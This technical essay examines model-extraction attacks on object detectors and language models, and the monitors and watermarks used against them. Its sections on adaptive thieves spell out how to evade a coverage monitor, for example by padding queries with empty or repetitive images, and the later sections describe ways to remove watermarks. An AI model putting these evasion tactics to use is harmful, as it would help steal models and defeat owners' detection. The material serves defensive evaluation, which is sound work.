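A detector can't scramble its boxes differently for each account, as B4B does with vectors, because two accounts that send the same photograph need the same box. A thief can therefore pool the answers from several accounts without converting them first.

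The owner can still combine the coverage records by marking every anchor that any of the accounts has reached, which takes almost no computation. As with decision trees, high joint coverage means little unless something else connects the accounts.

Language-model companies have described thefts on this scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributes 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese AI laboratories, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 exchanges per account. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned. Anthropic identified the groups by shared payment methods, synchronised timing and technical details of the requests. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees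 had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports a further 151 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that its countermeasures had reduced the harvested data by around 90 to 99%. These included account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The figures are the company's own, and most of the reduction may come from protecting the model's written reasoning, which was Anthropic's main focus and has no equivalent in a detector.

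The signs that linked those accounts don't depend on language, so a detector's owner can look for them too. Anthropic also describes the traffic as heavily concentrated on a few valuable abilities, such as coding. A group of accounts used to copy only a detector's ability to find pedestrians might also have low coverage, even after the owner merges their records, so coverage per class matters for linked accounts too.

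## Testing a monitor: small samples, rare thieves and attackers who know the defence

Any response to flagged accounts harms some innocent customers, and the number harmed depends on how often the monitor is wrong. OSD, the coverage monitor by Li and colleagues, is useful for learning to read published error rates because the paper's tables are detailed enough to recalculate the results.

### From accuracy to missed thieves

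Li and colleagues tested OSD in 12 settings, combining four victim models with three tasks (driving, everyday scenes and aerial photographs). Each setting had 28 simulated accounts, eight belonging to thieves and 20 to honest users. For each setting they report the accuracy (the share of accounts that OSD judged correctly) and the false-positive rate. They don't report the catch rate, but it can be calculated from the other two.

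For the Fast R-CNN victim on everyday scenes, OSD's accuracy of 0.857 means that it judged 24 of 28 accounts correctly and four wrongly. Its false-positive rate of 0.05 means that it wrongly flagged one of the 20 honest accounts. The other three errors must be thieves it missed, so it caught only five of eight, or 63%.

The same calculation for all 12 settings gives the totals below. Li and colleagues don't print these totals.

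| Version of OSD | Honest accounts flagged | Thieves missed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage stage alone | 34 of 240 (14%) | 3 of 96 (3%) |
| Coverage and confirmation, full vectors | 17 of 240 (7%) | 16 of 96 (17%) |
| Coverage and confirmation, shortened vectors | 10 of 240 (4%) | 14 of 96 (15%) |

The paper is inconsistent about the number of thieves. Two copy architectures, two attack methods and four runs of each combination would make 16 thieves per setting, but Li and colleagues state eight, and the printed accuracies are consistent with a total of 28 accounts.

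If the first and last rows describe the same accounts, confirmation (shifting a flagged account's large boxes and watching its later queries) cleared 24 of the 34 honest accounts that the coverage stage had flagged, and also 11 of the 93 thieves. The 4% counts only the honest customers whom OSD eventually blocks. All of the 14% whom the coverage stage flags receive shifted boxes first, so in a service with 10,000 honest customers, about 1,400 would get wrong boxes for a while.

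The errors are also spread unevenly across detectors. All three thieves who escaped the coverage stage were attacking a Fast R-CNN, and that model accounts for 12 of the 34 false flags. Someone who runs a two-stage detector should expect worse results than the averages in the table.

### What 20 accounts can establish

In some settings OSD flagged none of the 20 honest accounts, but this result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, all 20 accounts would still pass with probability 0.86²⁰, or about 5%.

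Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends the "rule of three". When n is larger than 30 and no event occurs among n people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's rate is about 3/n. The table applies the exact calculation to a monitor.

| Honest accounts tested, none flagged | The true rate could still be | Honest customers flagged in 10,000 |
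|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,390 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Catch rates are even less certain, because each setting has only eight thieves. Even when OSD caught all eight, its true miss rate could be as high as 31%. Each thief changes the catch rate by 12.5 percentage points, so differences between two victim models in a single setting mean little.

Combining the settings gives a larger sample. With 10 false flags among 240 honest accounts, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is about 2% to 7.5%. With 14 missed thieves among 96, the interval for the share missed is about 9% to 23%. These intervals treat every account as a separate customer, but each group of ten honest accounts was sampled at random from one image collection, so all 240 represent only six kinds of customer. The thieves used only two attack methods. A seventh kind of customer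 could have a false-positive rate well outside the interval.

### Thresholds chosen after the fact

Li and colleagues don't report their threshold values or explain how they chose them. The choice matters because adjusting a threshold on the test accounts will make the monitor look better than it is.

Suppose an owner sets the threshold just above the highest score among 20 honest accounts. A test on those accounts will show no false positives, even if the score is useless. The next honest customer of the same kind still has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all 20, a false-positive rate of almost 5%. OSD has at least seven such settings, including the similarity at which an anchor counts as reached, the size of a "large" box and the amount of the shift. With that many settings to adjust and only 28 accounts, it is easy to get good results by chance.

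Arp, Quiring and colleagues call this mistake biased parameter selection in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020). It is one of ten pitfalls they looked for in 30 papers from the leading security conferences, and every paper had at least three. The owner can avoid it here by picking the threshold using one set of accounts and measuring the error rates on another.

The two sets should also come from different periods. If the owner sets the threshold on accounts from January to June and tests it on July to September, the test includes new customers and new uses of the service, as real operation will. Arp and colleagues warn that mixing past and present data makes security systems look more capable than they are.

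A weakness of stored traffic is that some accounts the owner assumes to be honest may belong to thieves. Two or three hidden thieves hardly move a threshold set at the 99th percentile of 2,000 accounts, but a single one could ruin a threshold set just above the highest score, because the monitor would then accept anyone who steals no faster than that thief did. The owner should check the top-scoring accounts by hand before using the rest as examples of honest behaviour.

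### Ten thieves among 10,000 accounts

Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, ten of which belong to thieves, and OSD performs as well as it did in the tests. It would catch 85.4% of the thieves, or 8.5 on average, and would also flag 4.17% of the 9,990 honest accounts, or about 417. Only about 2% of the roughly 425 flagged accounts would belong to thieves.

In the tests, 82 of the 92 accounts that OSD flagged were thieves, which is 89%. The monitor is the same in both cases, but thieves made up 29% of the test accounts and make up 0.1% of the service. The general formula is

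share of flags that are right = c × t / (c × t + f × h)

where c is the catch rate, f the false-positive rate, t the number of thieves and h the number of honest accounts. Arp and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system catches 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. If attacks are outnumbered 100 to 1, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. They call it a fallacy to overlook this, because the error rates look excellent on their own.

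An owner doesn't know how many thieves there are, so it makes sense to test several possible numbers. With 100 thieves among the 10,000 accounts, 17% of the flags would be correct. For a specialised detector with 50 customers and one thief, about 30% would be correct, and the owner would have only three flags to investigate.

If ten of 10,000 accounts belong to thieves, the monitor would need a false-positive rate below 0.09% for half its flags to be correct. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take about 3,500 honest accounts with no flags. Few owners have that many customers to test on, so they should treat a flag as a reason to investigate an account, not as proof of theft.

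The list is still useful, because a flagged account is about 20 times as likely to be a thief as an account picked at random. A second, unrelated sign might be a payment card shared with a banned account. If that sign is also 20 times as common among thieves, the two together raise the probability from 0.1% to about 29%. A second coverage score computed from the same images would add very little, because it would be closely related to the first.

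Repeated checks produce more false alarms. OSD recalculates its score each time a buffer of objects fills up, and customers stay for years. If a monthly check had a 4.17% chance of flagging an honest customer and the checks were independent, 40% of honest customers would be flagged at least once a year. The true figure would be lower because real checks aren't independent, since a customer who keeps sending similar pictures mostly gets the same result. Model owners need the false alarm rate per customer per year, which the published tests don't provide.

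### Who the honest accounts were

Li and colleagues used two public image collections per task to simulate honest customers, and a different collection for the thieves.

| Task | Victim's training images | Thieves' images | Honest accounts' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | nuImages | BDD-100K | KITTI, TuSimple |
| Everyday scenes | COCO | VOC | Caltech-101, LVIS |
| Aerial photographs | AI-TOD | DOTA | VHR-10, RSOD |

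The simulated customers who send driving images cover quite a narrow range of scenes. KITTI was recorded in and around one German city, and TuSimple consists of motorway scenes, though BDD-100K is a large collection that its makers describe as diverse. A coverage monitor should easily tell these customers from thieves. None of the simulated customers resembles a photo archive, an agency or a reseller, which a real owner would find harder to tell from thieves.

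The test may be too hard in another respect. A random sample from KITTI shows many different streets, whereas a fixed camera sends images of the same street all day. For a service that mostly serves fixed cameras, the real false-positive rate could be lower than 4%.

A more serious problem is that thieves and honest customers never send pictures from the same collection, so the monitor might partly measure which collection the pictures come from. Arp and colleagues demonstrated this kind of error with software that recognises malicious Android apps. One such program, Drebin, found 96% of the malicious apps when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, but 85% when both came from Google's store. Its accuracy, the figure most people look at first, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address of Google's store was one of Drebin's five strongest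 signs of a harmless app.

Some honest accounts in the everyday-scene tests sent pictures from LVIS, which Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) describe as new labels for the 164,000 images of COCO, including its 118,000 training images. The victims' training images, and therefore OSD's anchor points, also came from COCO, so these accounts were sending images from the same source as the anchors, and quite possibly some of the same images. A random sample of LVIS pictures should therefore reach new anchors about as quickly as any random photographs can.

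The coverage monitor passed most such accounts, although it ought to flag them. The four everyday-scene settings had ten LVIS accounts each, or 40 in total. The coverage stage flagged 13 honest accounts in those settings, so even if all 13 had sent LVIS pictures, at least 27 of the 40 passed.

There are at least two possible explanations. The thieves used MEAOD and CloudLeak, which choose images that confuse the copy, and such images may reach more anchors than random ones. The accounts may also have sent different numbers of images, which would skew a score that falls with every query. Li and colleagues don't report how many images each account sent.

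If the first explanation is right, OSD detects a way of choosing pictures more than breadth. A thief who sends random photographs would then look like an LVIS customer and would probably pass. This attack is worth stopping, since random photographs gave most of MEAOD's result. It would have been easy to include in the test because it doesn't require training a copy.

### How much a thief has when caught

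The most encouraging result is that the thieves OSD caught had copies too poor to be useful when it detected them. Li and colleagues measured each copy's mAP50 at that point, and it was between 0.037 and 0.092, or 7% to 14% of the victim's, depending on the setting.

It is not clear whether "the moment of detection" comes before or after confirmation, during which the thief keeps collecting mostly correct answers.

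The figure also leaves out the thieves that OSD missed. Suppose 100 thieves attack. OSD catches 85 of them when their copies reach 10% of the victim's mAP50, and the other 15 finish with 70%, roughly as MEAOD's copies did. The average over all 100 is 19%, and more than half of that comes from the 15 who escaped. For an owner whose model is valuable to a single competitor, those 15 matter much more than the average, because one finished copy is enough to do the damage.

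Low scores at capture may also come with false alarms on new customers. Judging roughly by Koda and Morikawa's small theft, scores below 0.1 suggest that OSD acted after a few hundred images, when honest new customers are also easy to flag. An owner should therefore ask for separate error rates for accounts in their first week.

### Thieves who know the monitor

The thieves in the main tests behaved as if there were no monitor. Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers on the driving and everyday-scene tasks. They describe how attackers can slow the growth of coverage by adding background pictures without objects or by sending only pictures of common classes.

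The table below converts the published rates into the number of thieves missed, assuming each setting again had eight thieves and 20 honest accounts. For the YOLOv5 victim on driving scenes, the table uses an accuracy of 0.857 because the paper's printed figure, 0.853, is impossible with 28 accounts.

| Victim | Driving, ordinary thieves | Driving, adaptive thieves | Everyday scenes, ordinary thieves | Everyday scenes, adaptive thieves |
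|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| YOLOv5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| YOLOv7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast R-CNN | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total of 32 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 11 |

Of the 64 adaptive thieves, 23 escaped, compared with 8 of 64 ordinary ones. The 95% interval for the adaptive thieves' escape rate is about 25% to 48%. Seven of the eight adaptive thieves targeting the Fast R-CNN on everyday scenes escaped. The monitor's accuracy there was 0.714, the same as that of a monitor that never flags anyone.

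Li and colleagues conclude that OSD keeps "strong defense efficacy" against adaptive attacks, with "some degradation" noted in their conference slides. The monitor misses more than a third of the thieves, which is a problem for an owner who relies on it. Its accuracy is still mostly between 0.79 and 0.93 because 20 of the 28 accounts in each setting are honest and unaffected by the attackers' new behaviour. The paper doesn't report which of the two tricks the escaped thieves used or how good their copies were. Some of the copies may have been limited, because a thief who sends only common classes gives up the rare ones.

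The rates also appear unstable. With the YOLOv5 victim on everyday scenes, OSD flagged none of the honest accounts in the main test and two of 20 in the adaptive test. The attackers' behaviour can't have caused this difference, so either the honest accounts or the thresholds differed between the tests.

The tricks in this test were mild, and a thief could take the first one further. In the model used earlier to explain OSD's score, a thief with varied street scenes scores 0.048 percentage points per image after 100 images. Adding about 60 pictures of empty sky would lower the score to a threshold of 0.03, because they raise the number of queries without changing the coverage. Coverage grows more slowly later on, so the thief never needs more than about 250 empty pictures in total. They would cost at most 50 cents at the 2018 prices for image services.

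Counting objects instead of images closes this gap, but a thief can then pad the queries with pictures of one crowded car park, which contain many objects but reach hardly any new anchors. Suppose the owner flags accounts that reach more than 10% of the anchors within 10,000 objects, then restarts the count. In the same model, the thief can include about 214 varied pictures in every 1,000, so stealing 10,000 useful images takes about 47,000 queries. That is nearly five times as many queries as useful images, but still under $100 at those prices. If the owner also applies a 10% limit to the account's whole history, the thief gets only 214 varied pictures per account and must open more accounts. The owner then depends on linking those accounts, and an honest customer whose work needs varied pictures runs into the same limit.

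The test also didn't target the confirmation stage. Without any special skill, a thief who knows about the shift could either choose all the pictures in advance or send fewer large objects before the flag so that their share doesn't fall afterwards.

### A thief whose queries look random

For some simple models, cryptographers have shown that a thief can hide in traffic that no efficient monitor can tell apart from harmless traffic. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) study a learner who queries a function while an eavesdropper sees every question and answer, with both confidential drug research and model theft in mind. When the function is a model on a server, the learner is the thief and the eavesdropper is the monitor.

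A thief is a covert learner if an efficient program could imitate their queries using only random inputs and the target function's answers to them. The queries then give a monitor no information that it couldn't get from a customer who sends random inputs. This helps the thief only if the function can be copied with chosen inputs but not with random ones. Decision trees are thought to be functions of this kind.

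The thief masks each query. Suppose the function being stolen reads a string of four bits and returns 1 if the number of 1s in certain secret positions, here the first and the last, is odd, and 0 otherwise. The thief sends two random strings, 1011 and 1100, and receives 0 and 1. To learn the answer for 1000 without sending it, the thief adds the two random strings bit by bit, where 1 + 1 counts as 0, to get the mask 0111. The thief then adds the mask to 1000, sends the result, 1111, and receives 0. For this function, the answer to a sum of strings is the sum of the answers, so the mask's answer is 0 + 1 = 1. Adding that to the 0 received for 1111 removes the mask and gives 1, the correct answer for 1000.

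The monitor receives 1011, 1100 and 1111, but no record of which earlier strings went into the mask. With strings this short it could try every combination, and even with long strings it could find the right one by solving linear equations. The thief therefore flips a few bits of each mask at random. The monitor must then solve a system of linear equations over bits in which some of the equations are wrong, a problem called learning parity with noise. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. The flipped bits also make some of the thief's answers wrong, but the thief can correct for this by combining many of them.

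Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert learners exist for functions computed by decision trees whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of input bits. The proof assumes that even an attacker with far more than polynomial time can't solve the problem of learning parity with noise. This is a stronger form of a common cryptographic assumption, and it remains unproven. The eavesdropper can be any program that runs in polynomial time, so the result doesn't depend on how a particular monitor works. Canetti and Karchmer cite the decision-tree monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues and PRADA, the distance monitor, as defences that the result calls into question.

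The result has a gap that matters for images. The covert thief's traffic looks like uniformly random inputs. On a decision tree, such traffic would reach most of the leaves, so a coverage monitor might well flag it, but the monitor would then also have to flag every honest customer who sends random inputs. A seller of access to a decision tree for survey data might have such customers. For an object detector, a uniformly random input is a picture of coloured noise. No honest customer sends these, and the detector usually returns no detections for them, so an owner can refuse them without harming anyone.

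Canetti and Karchmer's theorems cover functions of bit strings, not neural networks that process photographs. To copy a detector covertly, a thief would need queries that look like ordinary photographs and also combine in a way that the thief can undo, and the masking method has no obvious equivalent for photographs. So the theory doesn't show that monitoring a detector is hopeless, but if the assumption holds, nobody can promise a monitor that works for every kind of model. The case for any monitor on a detector therefore depends on tests, which have to include thieves who know how it works.

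### A checklist for judging a monitor

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* still recommends, in 2026, reading about the ten pitfalls described by Arp and colleagues before designing an experiment, and suggests that this is a better use of a week than further tuning. The list below turns the pitfalls into questions about query monitors for object detectors. An owner can ask a vendor or their own engineers these questions, or use them to check a paper.

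1. **How many accounts were there, and how many did the monitor get wrong?** Ask for four numbers: honest accounts, honest accounts flagged, thieves and thieves missed. If a report gives only accuracy, compare it with the accuracy of never flagging anyone.

2. **How many different customers do the honest accounts represent?** Fifty random samples from one collection are one customer. Stored traffic from real accounts is best, and it should include the broadest ones, such as archives and resellers.

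3. **Do honest accounts and thieves ever send pictures from the same source?** At least one test should draw both from one collection. If the monitor's results collapse there, it was recognising the collection.

4. **Who chose the thresholds, and on which accounts?** They should come from earlier traffic that plays no part in the test. The report should print their values, so that another engineer can repeat the test.

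5. **How many flags will be right in this service?** Put the error rates and the service's own number of customers into the formula above, with one thief, ten and a hundred. Then estimate how long someone needs to investigate each flag. At 30 minutes each, 425 flags take more than 200 hours.

6. **How many honest customers will the monitor flag in a year?** An error rate per check isn't enough. The quickest way to find out is to let the monitor run for a few months without acting on its flags.

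7. **Does a simpler method do as well?** Arp and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier outperformed a neural network at finding security holes in program code, on the network's own data. For a detector, the obvious rival is to count the classes and the objects that each account has received. If that catches the same thieves, the owner doesn't need an encoder and 20,000 anchors.

8. **What did the simulated thieves know?** Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a minor fraction of the papers on stealing image classifiers state explicitly what the attacker knows. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker who knows the whole system. Give the code and the thresholds to an engineer who had no part in building the monitor, along with a budget of 50,000 queries, and ask for the best copy that the monitor doesn't flag.

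9. **Which kinds of theft did the test include?** It should cover random photographs in random order, pictures chosen by the copy, pictures from an image generator, padding with empty or repetitive scenes, a single valuable class, and one theft split among 16 accounts. Most of these need only a list of images, so a few hundred simulated thieves of each kind cost little.

10. **What did the thieves end up with?** Ask for the copy's mAP50 in each class, for the thieves the monitor missed as well as those it caught. A copy that is no better than a free detector did no harm, even if the monitor never noticed it.

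11. **When does someone repeat the test?** Retraining the detector changes its feature space, and new customers change the traffic. The error rates should be measured again after either, and the old ones shouldn't be used to justify blocking anyone in the meantime.

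## Marking the boxes so that a stolen detector can be recognised

If a thief gets past the monitor and obtains a working copy, the owner can only try to recognise the copy and prove where it came from. The owner can prepare for this by planting a watermark, a small peculiarity in the detector's answers, and later looking for it in other people's models. Koda and Morikawa's bounding-box watermarking makes the boxes around one narrow group of objects slightly too large. A model trained on those boxes learns the same error, while a model trained on other labels should not.

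### Marks in the model and marks in the answers

Li and colleagues claim that watermarks are ineffective against MEAOD. They argue that the copy can't learn enough about the victim, such as its decision boundary (where its answer changes from one class to another), because it trains on real photographs with the ordinary loss function. They didn't test this claim on any watermark.

The claim is plausible for marks that the owner builds into the victim model. Usually, the owner trains the model to give wrong answers on a secret set of odd pictures. A thief who never sends those pictures doesn't see the wrong answers, so the copy isn't trained to reproduce them.

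A mark in the answers, by contrast, reaches the thief as training data. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) puts such a mark in a classifier's answers. The server returns a wrong class for fewer than 0.5% of queries, chosen with a secret key so that the same image always gets the same answer. The thief's network memorises the wrong labels along with the correct ones.

A copied detector can learn the mark through the ordinary loss function, which penalises boxes that fit their labels badly. If each side of a returned box is 5% too long, a copy that draws the correct box has an overlap of only 0.907 with the label, and training pushes it towards the larger box. Koda and Morikawa trained their copies on real photographs with the returned boxes as labels, and the copies learned the mark.

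### Choosing the objects and enlarging their boxes

The owner first decides what share of objects to mark, for example 2%. They cut every object out of the training images and turn each one into a vector with a feature extractor. Koda and Morikawa used EfficientNet-B4, a standard image classifier. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm groups vectors that lie within a small distance ε of each other. The owner raises ε step by step until the largest group contains about 2% of the objects. In the VOC 2007 training set, which has 7,844 objects, 2% is about 157.

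This group, called the trigger cluster, consisted mostly of compact cars on VOC 2007. The method looks for the most tightly packed group because a copied detector can more easily learn a rule about similar objects, and because a thief will struggle to collect the clean examples of such a narrow group needed to undo the mark. An owner who already runs a coverage monitor probably shouldn't reuse its encoder here, because its training spreads objects evenly and would break up tight groups.

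For each query, the server runs the detector, crops each detected object and computes its vector. If the vector lies within ε of any member of the trigger cluster, the server multiplies the width and height of the object's box by a factor δ, keeping the centre fixed. With δ = 1.05, a 200 × 100 pixel car with corners at (100, 300) and (300, 400) gets a box of 210 × 105 pixels, with corners at (95, 297.5) and (305, 402.5). The true box covers 20,000 of the new box's 22,050 pixels, so the overlap is 0.907. A coverage monitor can run after the server sends its answer, but this step has to finish first, and a street scene with 19 objects requires computing 19 more vectors.

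The server marks every customer's answers because it doesn't know who the thief is. Splitting the theft among several accounts doesn't help the thief, since they all receive the same mark. The mark therefore also can't show which account stole the model.

### The suspiciousness score

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it a set of images that contain both trigger objects and others. The owner keeps the objects that the victim and the suspect both found, with the same class and sufficient overlap. For each of them, the owner compares the size of the suspect's box (w_g × h_g) with the size of the victim's (w_f × h_f):

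d = (w_g / w_f) × (h_g / h_f)

The suspiciousness score is the average over the trigger objects divided by the average over the other objects:

S = mean(d over trigger objects) / mean(d over other objects)

Three invented suspects show why the score is a ratio.

| Suspect | Average d, trigger objects | Average d, other objects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that learned the 5% mark fully | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
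| Copy that learned about half of it | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Independent model that draws every box 10% larger | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The division clears the third model and stops a thief from hiding the mark by shrinking all the copy's boxes by the same factor.

For the test to work, the owner has to compare the suspect's boxes with the victim's boxes as they were before marking, because comparing them with the marked boxes would cancel out the enlargement. The required overlap also has to be low enough to allow for the mark. A box made 20% wider and taller overlaps the original by only 0.69, so a threshold of 0.7 would discard the boxes that carry the evidence.

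### How well the mark takes hold

Koda and Morikawa ran their tests on VOC 2007, a set of traffic lights and signs, and a small subset of COCO. The victim was a YOLOv8s detector, and the copies used the smaller YOLOv8n. For comparison, they trained innocent models on the same photographs with human-drawn labels. The table gives the mAP50 in percent, with the strongest mark they tried (20% on 3% of objects).

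| Collection | Thief's images | Victim | Innocent model | Unmarked copy | Marked copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 2,259 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| Traffic signs | 692 | 96.6 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| COCO subset | 4,447 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 52.3 | 52.2 |

The mark doesn't make the copy worse, so it doesn't deter a thief who never expects the copy to be tested. The table also compares the victim's answers with human labels, which the main MEAOD results don't do. On two of the three collections, the answers were as useful to the thief as human labels, to within about a point.

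For each strength of mark, Koda and Morikawa trained 30 copies and 30 innocent models. The next table shows how often a copy scored higher than an innocent model, over all 900 pairs. A value of 100% means every copy scored above every innocent model, and guessing would give 50%. The "unmarked" column is for copies of a victim that didn't alter its boxes.

| Collection | Objects marked | Shrunk 20% | Shrunk 10% | Shrunk 5% | Unmarked | Enlarged 5% | Enlarged 10% | Enlarged 20% |
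|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 1% | 91.6 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| VOC 2007 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VOC 2007 | 3% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 93.4 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 12.1 | 20.1 | 52.1 | 95.1 |
| Traffic signs | 2% | 100 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 35.8 | 71.8 | 94.6 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 3% | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 38.1 | 90.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
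| COCO subset | 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.9 | 54.2 | 98.1 | 100 |
| COCO subset | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.8 | 94.7 | 100 | 100 |
| COCO subset | 3% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Koda and Morikawa highlight that enlarging boxes by 5% for 2% of objects separated copies from innocent models perfectly on VOC. The same setting reached only 94.7% on the COCO subset and 71.8% on traffic signs. Of the 54 marked settings, 32 gave perfect separation. The traffic-sign thief received only 768 objects, so marking 2% of them changed about 15 boxes. Marking 1% failed on VOC, where the cluster consisted of coarse, uninformative image fragments.

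The method also worked on copies with other designs. With a 20% enlargement on 2% of objects, RT-DETR copies were perfectly separable on all three collections, and Faster R-CNN copies were on two. The Faster R-CNN copies reached only 92.9% on traffic signs, probably because they were poor copies, with a mAP50 of 69.8%. Koda and Morikawa expect better copies to learn the mark better. A randomly chosen cluster did worse than a compact one on VOC (94.2% against 100%) and traffic signs (81.4% against 90.9%), but equally well on the COCO subset.

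A thief whose photographs differ from the victim's training data may receive fewer marked boxes than the owner planned. When the victim was trained on VOC and the thief sent COCO images, a planned share of 1% became 0.60% and the test failed, with copies outscoring innocent models in only 4% of pairs. A planned share of 3% became 0.63%, but the test worked perfectly, which suggests that the choice of cluster matters more than the share. These copies had a mAP of only 39.6%, and Koda and Morikawa conclude that such thieves are no great threat. However, MEAOD's copies, also made with photographs from another collection, were much better, so an owner should test this case with realistic thief images.

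### Could the test accuse an innocent model?

An innocent model should score about 1, but the "unmarked" column shows this is only roughly true. In most rows, unmarked copies scored below innocent models, probably because people drew slightly larger boxes around the trigger objects than the victim did, and the innocent models learned this from the labels. If the owner treats any score above 1 as proof of theft, they will wrongly identify some innocent models as stolen.

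The same bias explains why enlarging the boxes of 1% of the traffic signs by 5% gave 20.1%, while shrinking them gave 94.1%. The copies already differed from the innocent models in the direction of shrinking, and would have looked stolen in roughly 88% of pairs even without a mark. On the COCO subset, with 3% of objects chosen as the trigger, unmarked copies scored higher than innocent models in 86.4% of pairs. A high figure for a weak mark may therefore come mostly from the choice of objects. The owner can check this by scoring some innocent models and unmarked copies before turning on the mark.

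The threshold for an accusation has to come from innocent models. Even if all 30 innocent models score below it, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as 9.5%. The 30 models also differed only in their random seeds, so they represent a single competitor with one set of labels. Another company's labellers might happen to draw loose boxes around small cars, and its detector would then score like a copy.

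### What honest customers receive

Koda and Morikawa report the mAP of the copies but not of the marked answers that customers get. A 5% mark probably lowers mAP50 by a small fraction of a point, because a well-placed box still overlaps the object by about 0.9. Only boxes that barely passed before would fail, such as a loose box whose overlap drops from 0.54 to 0.49. On mAP50:95, a perfect box enlarged by 5% fails only the strictest of the ten thresholds, while one enlarged by 20% fails six.

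The mark falls on the same kind of object every time, so the average understates its effect on some customers. If the trigger is compact cars, a customer with a car park camera may get a large share of boxes that are too big. This hardly matters for counting cars, but it does matter for estimating distance from the bottom edge of the box. In the earlier example of a car 10 metres ahead, a 5% enlargement moves that edge down by 3.75 pixels, which makes the car appear 9.8 metres away. A 20% enlargement makes it appear 9.1 metres away. An owner whose customers steer vehicles or robots should choose trigger objects that play no part in those decisions, or do without the mark.

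### Attempts to remove the mark

Koda and Morikawa tried three ways of removing the mark from a stolen model. They set its smallest weights to zero, trained it further on images with correct boxes (between 77 and 495 images, depending on the collection), and used neural attention distillation, which makes the model's inner layers imitate those of a cleaned version of it. In each case, they found the mark hard to remove without making the model worse at detecting objects. All three tests used a 20% enlargement, so they don't show whether a 5% mark would survive.

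They also simulated a thief who can recognise 80% of the marked objects and restore their original boxes. With a 5% mark on 3% of objects, separation fell from 100% to 72.1% on VOC and from 90.9% to 41.1% on traffic signs, but stayed at 99.6% on the COCO subset. A real thief would find this hard, because the victim's boxes also differ from the true ones on unmarked objects. A thief who checks the victim's answers by drawing 50 boxes by hand will see about one marked object if 2% are marked.

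Attacks on marks in classifiers have also improved. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues cut the success rate of existing marks by at least 88.79%, using only a small set of suitable images. The language-model study *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) suggests that a thief could train a second copy from the first, using different queries. The second detector would learn from boxes that the first had enlarged, so it might inherit a weaker version of the mark.

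MEAOD's label repair is a more immediate concern, because it is part of a published attack on detectors. There appears to be no published test of box marking and label repair together. The repair removes some boxes and adds others but doesn't resize the ones it keeps, so most of the mark should survive, though the added boxes could dilute it. If the thief has 140 boxes enlarged by 5% and the repair adds 15 correctly sized ones for similar objects, the average enlargement falls to about 4.5%. Once the copy has learned the mark, the boxes it adds will probably be enlarged too.

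MEAOD's choice of images may weaken the mark more than its repair does. Few of its web pictures of rare classes will contain compact cars, so the mark would cover a smaller share of the thief's data. In the tests, the size of that share sometimes determined whether separation was perfect or failed.

A thief could also take the classes from the victim and the boxes from a free detector. This would completely remove the mark for common objects such as cars, even if the thief didn't know which ones the owner had marked. It would work less well for specialised classes that free detectors can't find. An owner can simulate each of the two attacks with only one more training run on answers already collected.

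### Persuading a court or a platform

Before accepting a high score as evidence of theft, a judge or hosting platform has to rule out that the owner invented the test after seeing the suspect model. Szyller and colleagues propose registering the evidence in advance. The owner publishes a timestamped cryptographic hash of the model and the mark, which keeps both secret but would no longer match if either were changed. In a dispute, the owner privately gives the originals to the judge, who checks them against the hashes and then runs the test on the suspect's public interface. The accused can rebut the claim with an earlier timestamp for their own model. The owner of a detector would register the trigger cluster, ε, δ, the test images and the threshold.

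Registration doesn't stop a dishonest owner from claiming someone else's model. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed how an accuser could do this without having seen the accused model. They altered pictures so that independently trained classifiers would all make the same kind of mistake, then presented those mistakes as their watermark. They trained a face-analysis model and used it to make a false claim against Amazon's Rekognition. Rekognition gave the "watermarked" answer on 68% of the pictures, above the strictest threshold of 59% for a standard watermark. The accuser can register these pictures before the accused model exists, so the timestamps look genuine. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same fraud with fingerprints, which identify a model by its existing behaviour instead of a planted mark.

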